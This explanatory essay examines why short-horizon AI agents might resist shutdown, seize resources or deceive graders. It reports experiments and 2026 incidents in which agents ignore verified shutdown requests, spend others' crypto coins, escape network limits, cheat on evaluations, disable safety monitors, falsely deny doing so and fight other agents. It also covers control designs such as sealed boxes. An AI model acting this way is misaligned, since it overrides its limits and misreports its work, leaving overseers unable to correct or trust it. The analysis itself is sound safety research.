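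It is harder to tell whether a model resists shutdown because it is trying to finish the task or because it misunderstood the instructions. Telling the model that shutdown takes priority removes the ambiguity, but it may also change the goal of a model that aims to do what the user asks. The model might have understood all along that staying on would help with the maths, and then given more weight to the new instruction. Perfect compliance after a clarification is therefore compatible with both explanations.

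Testing the last row of the table would distinguish them, but neither group did. The models in these experiments received no score, so any concern about scores must have carried over from their training. A better test would be to train a model on tasks where only finished work earns reward, then see whether it obeys an unambiguous instruction to stop.

How much protection a short horizon gives depends on why a model resists interruption. A model that resists to finish its task has no reason to resist afterwards, as LeCun said of the coffee robot. A model that values survival for its own sake would care about what happens after the task, so it wouldn't have a short horizon.

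### Shutdown requests during coding work

Palisade's experiments gave every model the same maths test, which newer models may recognise. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. It used two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Seven models were tested on 50 tasks or conversations from each source, with six kinds of request each inserted at ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests.

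The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In an earlier version of the experiment, the requests were plain text that the models could not verify, and most models complied less often. The researchers also hid fake requests in files and data that the models read during the task, to see whether the models would stop when they shouldn't. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

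| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

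An agent may ignore a shutdown request because it has good reason to suspect the request is fake. Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine requests when it couldn't check them, but it stopped for only one fake request. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of genuine requests but stopped for most of the fake ones.

But suspicion doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. When a message told it to stop because it had almost used up its token budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

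Two patterns are consistent with the models wanting to finish the task. Models that could check the signature were most compliant when the message said that the task had been cancelled, which left them with nothing to finish. This held in all three collections, but in the runs without a signature check, a human overseer's request for an emergency halt was the most effective. On SWE-bench, failures also rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, and more of the models explained that they were nearly done. We should expect this if the reward comes only on completion, because near the end the whole reward is still at stake and little work remains. On Terminal-Bench, the failure rate peaked in the middle and then fell, partly because Qwen became less suspicious of the requests.

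The stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. On SWE-bench about half of the failures came with no explanation, and Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason doesn't establish a model's motivation. They tested only how models respond once a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as compliant. Unlike in Palisade's tests, the models also had no opportunity to tamper with the shutdown mechanism.

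### Whether the evidence supports catastrophic conclusions

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that future systems probably will too, unless developers intervene. But he doubts this shows that they would resist shutdown when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

He gives four reasons for doubting that Palisade's results support this conclusion. The models weren't doing anything harmful when the shutdown came. Palisade ran only one study of one task. With clear instructions, the remaining problem was largely confined to Grok 4, one of 13 models. The DeepMind team eliminated the behaviour in three models by clarifying the instructions further.

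The newer tests partly answer his complaint about relying on one task, since they cover many tasks and different models. The low rates support his view that strong resistance is uncommon. But the tests weaken the suggestion that a clear request is enough to stop a model, because some models continued after confirming that the request was genuine. None of this shows what a model would do if it knew that continuing would be catastrophic. Palisade's evidence bears much more directly on the narrower question of whether an agent with a short task may resist interruption, since the models had nothing to protect except the maths problems.

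Thorstad also criticises two formal arguments. In one, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of goals that would have performed perfectly in training. They show that in some new situations most of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that training does shape behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a model that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. The result also requires an agent that hardly discounts future rewards, so it doesn't apply to a short-horizon agent.

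The other argument comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who also co-wrote *ShutdownMod*. He considers an agent that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, press the button itself, or leave it alone. He proves, under six assumptions, that an agent that prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed will stop the person from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it. One assumption is that the agent has no preference for or against interfering with the button in itself.

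Thorstad objects that this ignores how a request can change what an agent prefers to do. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than not eat it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could likewise warn an agent that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that respects human wishes might prefer to comply. The robot in the Off-Switch Game reasons similarly. However, these reasons apply only to an agent that cares about the harm or about the people asking. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task has no such reason to comply unless ignoring the request would lower the score.

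### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's theorem suggests addressing this problem by training agents to have no preference between being shut down early and running for longer. He calls the idea "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run. Such an agent prefers a good 10-minute run to a bad one, but has no preference between a 10-minute run and an hour-long run.

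In the payback model, this would eliminate the gain from preventing an interruption. The precaution takes two minutes whether the run is short or long, so it makes the agent's result worse either way. The agent would have accepted this loss for a better chance of a long run, but it no longer values that chance, so it should leave the interruption alone.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents this way in gridworlds where the agent collects coins and can press a button to postpone its shutdown. The method, called DReST, works as follows:

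1. The agent plays the same gridworld several times, and each run may be short or long depending on whether it presses the button.
2. After each run, the agent's basic reward is the coins it collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length. A perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one.
3. The reward is reduced if the agent has already chosen that length in the series, and it shrinks further with each repetition.
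4. The training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, as usual.

Suppose that each repetition of a run length multiplies the reward for that length by 0.9, and that the agent plays four perfect runs. If all four are long, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.4. If two are long and two are short, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9, or 3.8. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs does best by choosing between the lengths at random and collecting as many coins as it can at whichever length it chooses.

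The researchers measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*), which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects at each length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures in gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues have extended the work to language models.

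But a perfectly neutral agent in these gridworlds still postpones its shutdown about half the time. Choosing at random is evidence that it has no preference between shorter and longer runs. The safety argument also requires that it therefore won't give anything up to run for longer, but an agent could learn to randomise in training without acquiring this general indifference. A better test would make the agent give something up to postpone shutdown and check whether it stops postponing.

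Thorstad's main objection is that the method makes agents worse at their work. Suppose a short run lets the agent collect one coin and a long run lets it collect 100. An ordinary agent would always postpone shutdown and collect 100, but a neutral one would average about 50 and still get a perfect score for Usefulness. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

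An agent that is neutral about how long it runs loses nothing if people decide when the run ends. It loses something only when it can influence the length of its run, which its designers don't want it to do. But many agents also have to decide when their work is finished, and a neutral one may stop too early on a task that needs more time.

POST also doesn't remove other instrumental goals. Extra computing power or a more generous grader would improve the agent's result in a run of any length, so an agent with no preference between short and long runs has as much reason to seek them as any other agent.

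## Taking resources, access and time for immediate use

Even an agent that nobody interrupts may do better with more resources. Within a single episode, the useful ones mostly already exist: extra running time, computing power (compute), a password or other credential, permission to use a system, or a small sum of money. The agent can use any of these almost immediately. Factories, a good reputation and political influence usually take months or years to build, so they rarely meet the payback condition. A short horizon therefore gives an agent more reason to take existing resources, which may belong to somebody else, than to build new ones.

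### How long a detour is worth

Suppose a job would take an agent *W* minutes. The agent could first spend *a* minutes getting more compute, which would let it work *k* times as fast. The job would then take *a* + *W*/*k* minutes in total, which is less than *W* if

*a* < *W*(1 − 1/*k*)

| Length of job | Longest worthwhile detour, doubling the speed | Longest worthwhile detour, ten times the speed |
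|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 7 hours 12 minutes |

It is never worth spending more time getting extra compute than the job would take without it, however fast the compute is. If the attempt might fail, the limit falls in proportion to the chance of success, so a 50% chance of doubling the speed of a 60-minute job justifies spending at most 15 minutes. An agent working on short jobs therefore has little reason to look for compute unless some is quickly available.

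Saving time also has to improve the agent's score. If the score depends only on whether the answer is correct and the agent has hours to spare, it gains nothing by finishing early. If it instead has a fixed deadline and earns more points for doing more work, the same formula applies, with *W* as the time available.

The limit is much looser when the agent can't finish without the resource. Suppose a 10-minute job has a one-hour deadline, earns a reward only on completion, and requires a password that the agent doesn't have. The agent could spend up to 50 minutes looking for the password and still earn the reward, whereas a resource that doubled its speed on the same job would save only five minutes. Several of the best-documented incidents involve agents that were blocked in this way.

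### A model in which taking resources is free

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave a mathematical version of the claim that agents tend to gather resources. Their model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent places a value on the final state of each region and always chooses the strategy with the highest total value.

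The results concern a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. The paper calls a course of action there a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and never leaves the agent with less than it put in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things:

1. If the agent can get a cheap lunch using only resources that its best strategy leaves idle, then at least one of its best strategies takes resources from the region.
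2. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every best strategy takes resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region could matter to it.

In their example, each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit gives it one unit of energy, which it can use to change a 0 to a 1 somewhere else. If there are enough 0s in the other regions and the agent doesn't care about the region where people live, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one.

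The argument about the bits depends on this agent having no deadline, so that it can add steps to its plan whenever they would raise its total. The theorems still hold with a deadline, but the resources then have to arrive soon enough to be useful. The agent can burn only one bit per region at each step, so with ten steps it could burn at most ten bits in the region where people live, though it would still have a reason to take them.

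The model also largely leaves out the resources an agent must use up to get more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which take energy to make and later produce at least as much, but their formal definition is stricter because it rules out even a temporary loss. They accept that an agent would leave people's resources alone if taking them used up more than it gained. They find this implausible because the Earth's surface is so rich in energy, with sunlight alone bringing about ten million joules to each square metre every day. Their argument is reasonable for an agent with years to spare, but much weaker for one with a short horizon, because a solar panel can't produce the energy used to make it in an afternoon.

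If people might resist, the model predicts that the agent will trade with them only while trade brings in more than force would. The model can include other agents only by assuming that the agent already knows how to predict them, and the paper leaves competition between similarly powerful agents to later work. The model also assumes that the agent finds the best possible strategy, which a real system may not do.

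### Early cases

Two reports from 2024 describe AI systems taking extra time and access. *The AI Scientist*, by Lu and colleagues, describes a system that writes and runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This easily passes the test above, because changing a limit takes seconds and the extra time is useful immediately. The system may not have been disregarding a rule, though, because it could edit the code containing the limit and may have treated the limit as just another setting.

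The other case comes from OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, which describes the model's safety tests. In one security exercise, the program o1 had to attack failed to start because of a fault. The model gained access to the system running the test and used it to get the answer. OpenAI considered this benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but wrote that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Because the exercise was impossible as it stood, almost any detour to gain that access was worthwhile if it left time to finish.

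Over-eager instruction-following would explain both cases equally well. A model that has learned to do what people ask may assume that a request covers whatever is necessary to complete it. Such a model still takes resources for instrumental reasons, but to finish the job for the user rather than to get a high score. Clear limits should stop a model that has misunderstood what the user would accept, but a model that cares only about its score will respect those limits only if breaking them would lower its score.

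### Money and access in 2026

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training a model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family on a task that included publishing code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Publishing there requires a small fee in test coins, which have no market value. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had given the model no money for the fee and no permission to spend from accounts it found itself. The model first tried to get free test coins. When that failed, it checked 362 addresses until it found one with enough coins that it could spend, and it paid the fee from there. It then reported the task as complete without mentioning whose coins it had used.

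The coins had no market value, but the agent needed them to finish the task, so the gain clearly came within the task. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the model's reasoning, in which it asked whether using the funds was ethical and decided they were "effectively abandoned". This resembles the third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, because the model gave the owner's claim some weight, but less than it gave to finishing the task.

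The model hadn't simply overlooked the question of permission, though an over-eager assistant might have reasoned in the same way. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that the model relied on its own view of the likely harm when it should have had the owner's permission. The omission from the final report is harder to interpret. A model seeking a high score would have reason to leave out something the grader might penalise, but ordinary progress reports also leave out a lot of detail. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* explains that OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, after expanding its monitoring. That was three months after the run, presumably too late to affect the score.

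OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model designed to work by itself for long periods. The test was based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that kept it off the public internet, then posted its entry. Earlier models had given up on posting their entries.

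Conflicting instructions are a good explanation of why the model tried to post to GitHub, but a weaker one of why it kept going for an hour after running into a barrier. Continuing made sense, though, if it saw the public entry as the last step of the task. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. This suggests that forgetting was at least part of the problem.

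In another case from the same post, the model learned that other systems had already solved its problem and tried to get their private solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A finished solution is about the biggest speed-up an agent can get, so the gain was again inside the task. Over-eager instruction-following is a less likely explanation here, because OpenAI had asked the model to solve the problem, not to copy someone else's answer. But the model told the user that it was getting around a security check, which we would not expect from an agent trying to hide a violation from its grader.

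OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines whole runs instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into some belonging to other employees, for no good reason that OpenAI could identify. So at least some of this behaviour doesn't seem to bring the model any benefit.

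In September OpenAI published six more reports, which Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* summarises. In one, a model looking for revenue figures used credentials that strangers had accidentally exposed online. One credential worked but didn't give it the figures, so it made them up. In another, agents in training left notes for one another on a shared internal system and used them to improve their answers. OpenAI pointed out that this can unintentionally increase the compute effectively available to an agent. Reading another agent's result takes seconds, so even an agent on a very short task could benefit. OpenAI also warned that the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often such things happen, according to CNA's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*.

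Not every case of an agent taking resources can be explained by a benefit to its current task. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, an agent that could do things like plan trips. Its developers discovered that it had diverted computing hardware meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. Mining wouldn't help it plan a trip unless it could spend the coins before the task ended, and nobody had asked it to mine. Neither a short-term benefit nor over-eager instruction-following explains this well, so the incident is poor evidence for either.

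OpenAI describes a security exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had GPT-5.6 Sol work its way through a practice network. The model used outside services and a credential that another lab's agent had left in public view. The Institute considered these actions unsanctioned, though OpenAI says the model was trying to complete the exercise. If so, any benefit to the model would have come within the task, but a model asked to attack a network may also interpret that request too broadly.

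### When another agent wants the same machine

Taking a resource becomes harder when other agents fight back. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this by giving several agents access to the same computer system and telling them to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. It didn't tell them about one another at first. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars", get stuck in "conflict loops"* (2026), they began fighting within four hours of noticing one another, after deciding that the others were interfering on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of accounts and sabotaged each other's work, and some tried to disguise what they were doing.

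Controlling the machine helped each agent with its current task, because the jobs were incompatible and an agent that lost control would probably fail. Over-eager instruction-following explains how the conflict started, since each agent was doing what Anthropic had told it to do, but it doesn't fully explain the escalation. One agent running Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, considered locking out its rivals and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

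Other agents agreed truces, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. That could be good behaviour, but it could also be the better strategy for an agent that cares only about its task. Doubling the speed of a 60-minute job saves 30 minutes, and three ten-minute rounds of fighting would use up all of that time.

### An agent in a sealed room

Designers could remove the incentive to take outside resources by making sure that nothing outside can affect the score before it is final. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent around this idea. They called it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, where "myopic" means that it maximises reward only for the current episode. It works as follows:

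1. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside world.
2. The agent acts only by showing text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.
3. The door stays shut during the episode. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero for any steps that were left.
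4. The next episode begins only when an operator is back in the room and starts it.

The agent might persuade the operator to do something in the outside world, but its score is final before the operator can do it. Because the agent's actions can't affect its current score through the outside world, it has no incentive to control anything there.

The agent also has to learn this from experience. Suppose it considers two theories. In one, its reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, which someone could change after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything the agent has seen. But an agent that believed the second would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging for someone to change the number.

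Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour theories that need little memory during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ units of memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, needing ten extra units cuts a theory's starting weight to about a thousandth. Tracking a small room should take less memory than tracking the room and the world outside it, so the agent should come to prefer theories that ignore outside events until the episode is over.

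They call a theory *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent caused during the same episode. Their safety theorem shows that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually plans only with benign theories. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes, so it should be useful as well as unambitious.

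These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must start with a set of theories that includes the true one. In effect, it has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives, so nobody could run it. Every theory that is accurate enough but not benign must also use more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for this, since successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but they present it only as a proof of concept. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer and that no information leaves the room while the door is shut. The theorem concerns the long run, so it doesn't guarantee that early episodes are safe.

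Agents with internet access don't meet these conditions because the outside world can affect their score while they are still working. For the OpenAI model with the test coins, the path to a finished task ran through its search, somebody else's account, the fee and the published code. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar cases, which cuts the same path that the sealed room does. But the GitHub case shows that a capable model may find a way past such a barrier. According to OpenAI, its agents also gained internet access and entered third-party systems during the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shared internal systems can also connect an agent to the outside, as the notes between training runs did.

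Cutting off all outside access would make an agent useless for many jobs, such as booking a flight or repairing a live website. Research tasks are easier to isolate, because developers could give the agent a read-only saved copy of the web.

Even a perfectly sealed room contains the operator, who decides the agent's score. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and that the answer will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

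## Manipulating the people and systems that judge the work

Any agent that cares about its score has the same incentive as the agent in the sealed room to convince whoever judges its answer. As an episode gets shorter, resisting interruption and gathering resources tend to become less worthwhile, but deceiving the grader can become more worthwhile.

### Why less time favours deception

Suppose an agent has failed at a task. If it admits this, it gets 20 points for partial progress. If it claims success, it gets 100 points, unless a reviewer finds the fault before the score is final, in which case it gets nothing. The reviewer takes four hours on average to find the fault, and the chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long the review has lasted, so the chance that the reviewer has not found it after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/4).

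| Time before the score is final | Chance that the reviewer finds the fault | Expected points for claiming success | Points for admitting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4% | 96 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 22% | 78 | 20 |
| 4 hours | 63% | 37 | 20 |
| 8 hours | 86% | 14 | 20 |

With these invented numbers, the agent does better by falsely claiming success whenever the score becomes final within about 6.4 hours of the claim. Typing that all the tests passed takes only seconds. The length of the work doesn't matter, so if a company's staff approve two weeks' worth of engineering after a ten-minute look, the agent is in the first row of the table.

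If the developers also take away 100 points from an agent they catch in time, the break-even point falls from 6.4 hours to about two. Even a penalty as large as the prize therefore doesn't deter the agent if the review is quick. The agent loses no points for a fault that the reviewer finds the next day.

Alex Mallen makes a similar point in *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. He considers an on-episode reward seeker, an AI that wants only a high score on the current episode. Such an AI might not mind getting caught, because the current episode is its only chance to get what it wants. Mallen therefore expects developers to notice reward seekers early, perhaps through tests that invite a model to reveal its aims. But he warns that training against whatever they notice may produce an AI that is better at hiding, or one that cares about lasting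 influence.

An agent can get its work approved by making bad work look good, by altering the test or the record of what happened, or by influencing the person who decides. Closer inspection helps catch work that only looks good, while preventing tampering requires tests and logs that the agent can't access. Neither measure helps much if the agent has persuaded the reviewer to side with it.

### The argument that advanced agents will tamper with their reward

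*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the best-known argument for expecting this behaviour. Michael Cohen, who also worked on the sealed-room agent, explained it in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number and gives it to an agent as its reward. Two theories fit everything the agent has seen so far: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number that the camera sees. The designers want the agent to believe the first. The argument that it will come to believe the second, and act on it, has six premises:

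1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms theories about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it tests its theories when a test is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming preference for the theory about the box.
4. Testing the theories is cheap.
5. If the agent can act in enough different ways, some plan would probably give it lasting control of its reward, and it would find that plan.
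6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

The agent could test the theories by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would follow the number on the paper, which would refute the theory about the box. As Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract, no observation can refute the idea that what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself. The agent then does best by controlling what the camera sees. If it wants to keep that control forever, it also has to stop anyone from interfering, which in Cohen's version means taking over the world and using its resources to protect the camera.

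A short horizon mainly weakens the fourth premise. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave this way, because experiments take up more of the time it cares about. A five-minute test uses a twelfth of an hour-long episode but half of a ten-minute one. The second premise then helps the designers, since a rational agent won't gather information it has no time to use.

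However, an agent may not need to run the experiment. A language model that has practised on thousands of coding tasks could begin the next one already expecting a test suite to decide its score. It would have done any experimenting during training, so the experiment would not set back its current task.

A short horizon also weakens the last two premises as reasons to expect a catastrophe, because the agent has to control its grader only until the score is final. But a short horizon makes minor tampering more attractive. Cohen argued that an agent wouldn't settle for changing a line of its own code, because people would notice and shut it down, and it would lose all its later reward. That wouldn't deter an agent that cares only about the next ten minutes, because it loses nothing if people shut it down tomorrow.

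The first and third premises don't depend on the horizon. Cohen thinks the third fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that records wins. The third premise is more plausible for an agent whose job already requires it to understand computers. A coding agent, for example, might consider two theories, that it should write a program that works or that it should write one that passes the tests, and it needs only a little more knowledge to tell them apart.

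Some researchers object that trained agents needn't want reward at all, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, much as a breeder picks the best dog in a litter without the dog ever learning that there was a competition. Cohen replied that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can tamper with that observation. This is a good reply for agents that have to work out their goal as they go, but it is weaker for an agent trained for one narrow job, as Cohen accepts.

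### Making bad work look good

The incentive doesn't require an agent that reasons about its reward. Training can produce misleading answers by strengthening whichever ones the graders accepted.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to judge each of the model's answers, which were either responses to questions about a long passage or computer programs. After the training, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programs.

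The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people thought of trying. Nobody had asked it to mislead anyone. The reviewers worked under a time limit, and a person with a whole day might have found many of these faults.

Later work found the same problem in much more capable models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the most common failures in deployed systems were simple deceptions, such as a model pretending to have completed a task. A short-horizon agent has good reason to lie in this way, because it benefits as soon as someone believes the lie.

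OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also tried to reduce the problem by teaching o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate at which the models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to the task fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A few serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautioned that the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

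Developers may also be able to benefit from an agent's narrow horizon. Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so a single conversation can contain more than one. If developers ask an agent to check its own work for mistakes and score that check separately, the agent has no reason to protect its earlier score during the check. This works only if the agent believes the scores are separate and the developers can tell an honest check from a false one. If one score covers both, the agent has as much reason to lie in the check as in the work.

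### Altering the test or the record

Tampering differs from submitting misleading work because it changes the grader's method or its result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the reward is usually a number that a computer program calculates from information about the world. An agent may have an incentive to change the program, its output or the human feedback that developers use to train the program. The paper compares changing the output to putting an electrode in a rat's brain to stimulate pleasure directly.

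An agent can also exploit the program's faults without changing it. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

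METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon in hours of skilled human work. The cheating made this almost impossible, because the result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

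METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Based on other evidence, METR believes the model is not far ahead of its rivals.

A grader that missed the cheating would have rated the model far higher than one that noticed it. This shows the incentive in practice, though it doesn't prove that the model was seeking a score. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. As with Palisade's shutdown tests, any concern about scores must have carried over from training, unless the model understood its task as making the tests pass. Agents in July's attack on Hugging Face also seemed to focus mainly on how their scorer worked.

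METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. It credited OpenAI with not training the model on its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. But METR could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

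This complicates OpenAI's claim that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is better behaved. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop probably reflects some real improvement, but a model that hid its misbehaviour better would also draw fewer flags.

### The monitoring incidents of October 2026

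In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring system while working on internal coding tasks. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent was fixing a testing system under instructions not to send messages on Slack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the agent took these instructions to cover automatic safety notifications to the company's security team, and suppressed them.

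Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying code from another project. When the user asked about this, the agent replied that it "did not remove an enabled monitor", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI said the reply was false.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company did not rate the two incidents among its most severe, and it is making monitoring harder to disable.

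OpenAI said that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The company said it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior" and is still investigating whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tend to avoid monitoring and look for ways to justify it.

Overzealous instruction-following explains the Slack case fairly well, since a ban on messages could seem to cover alerts. It explains the denial less well, because no instruction required a false answer. According to a column in Mint, the agent had acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the monitoring was gone, which would rule out a failure to notice. A short-horizon agent would have a motive to give the false answer if it expected the user's opinion to affect its score. It could also just not mention the matter,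 as the model that spent someone else's test coins did.

But the reports don't mention any benefit to either agent's score from weakening the monitoring. Developers could test for one by varying whether an alert can reach the grader before the score is final. An agent that cares about its score should interfere more often when alerts can arrive in time. An agent that misreads its instructions, or one that avoids monitoring for its own sake, should interfere about equally often either way, and telling those two apart would take further tests with clearer instructions.

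### Influencing a person

In the cases above, the agent changes what the grader sees or how the grading works. It can also try to change the grader's mind, and an ordinary conversation gives it plenty of time to do so.

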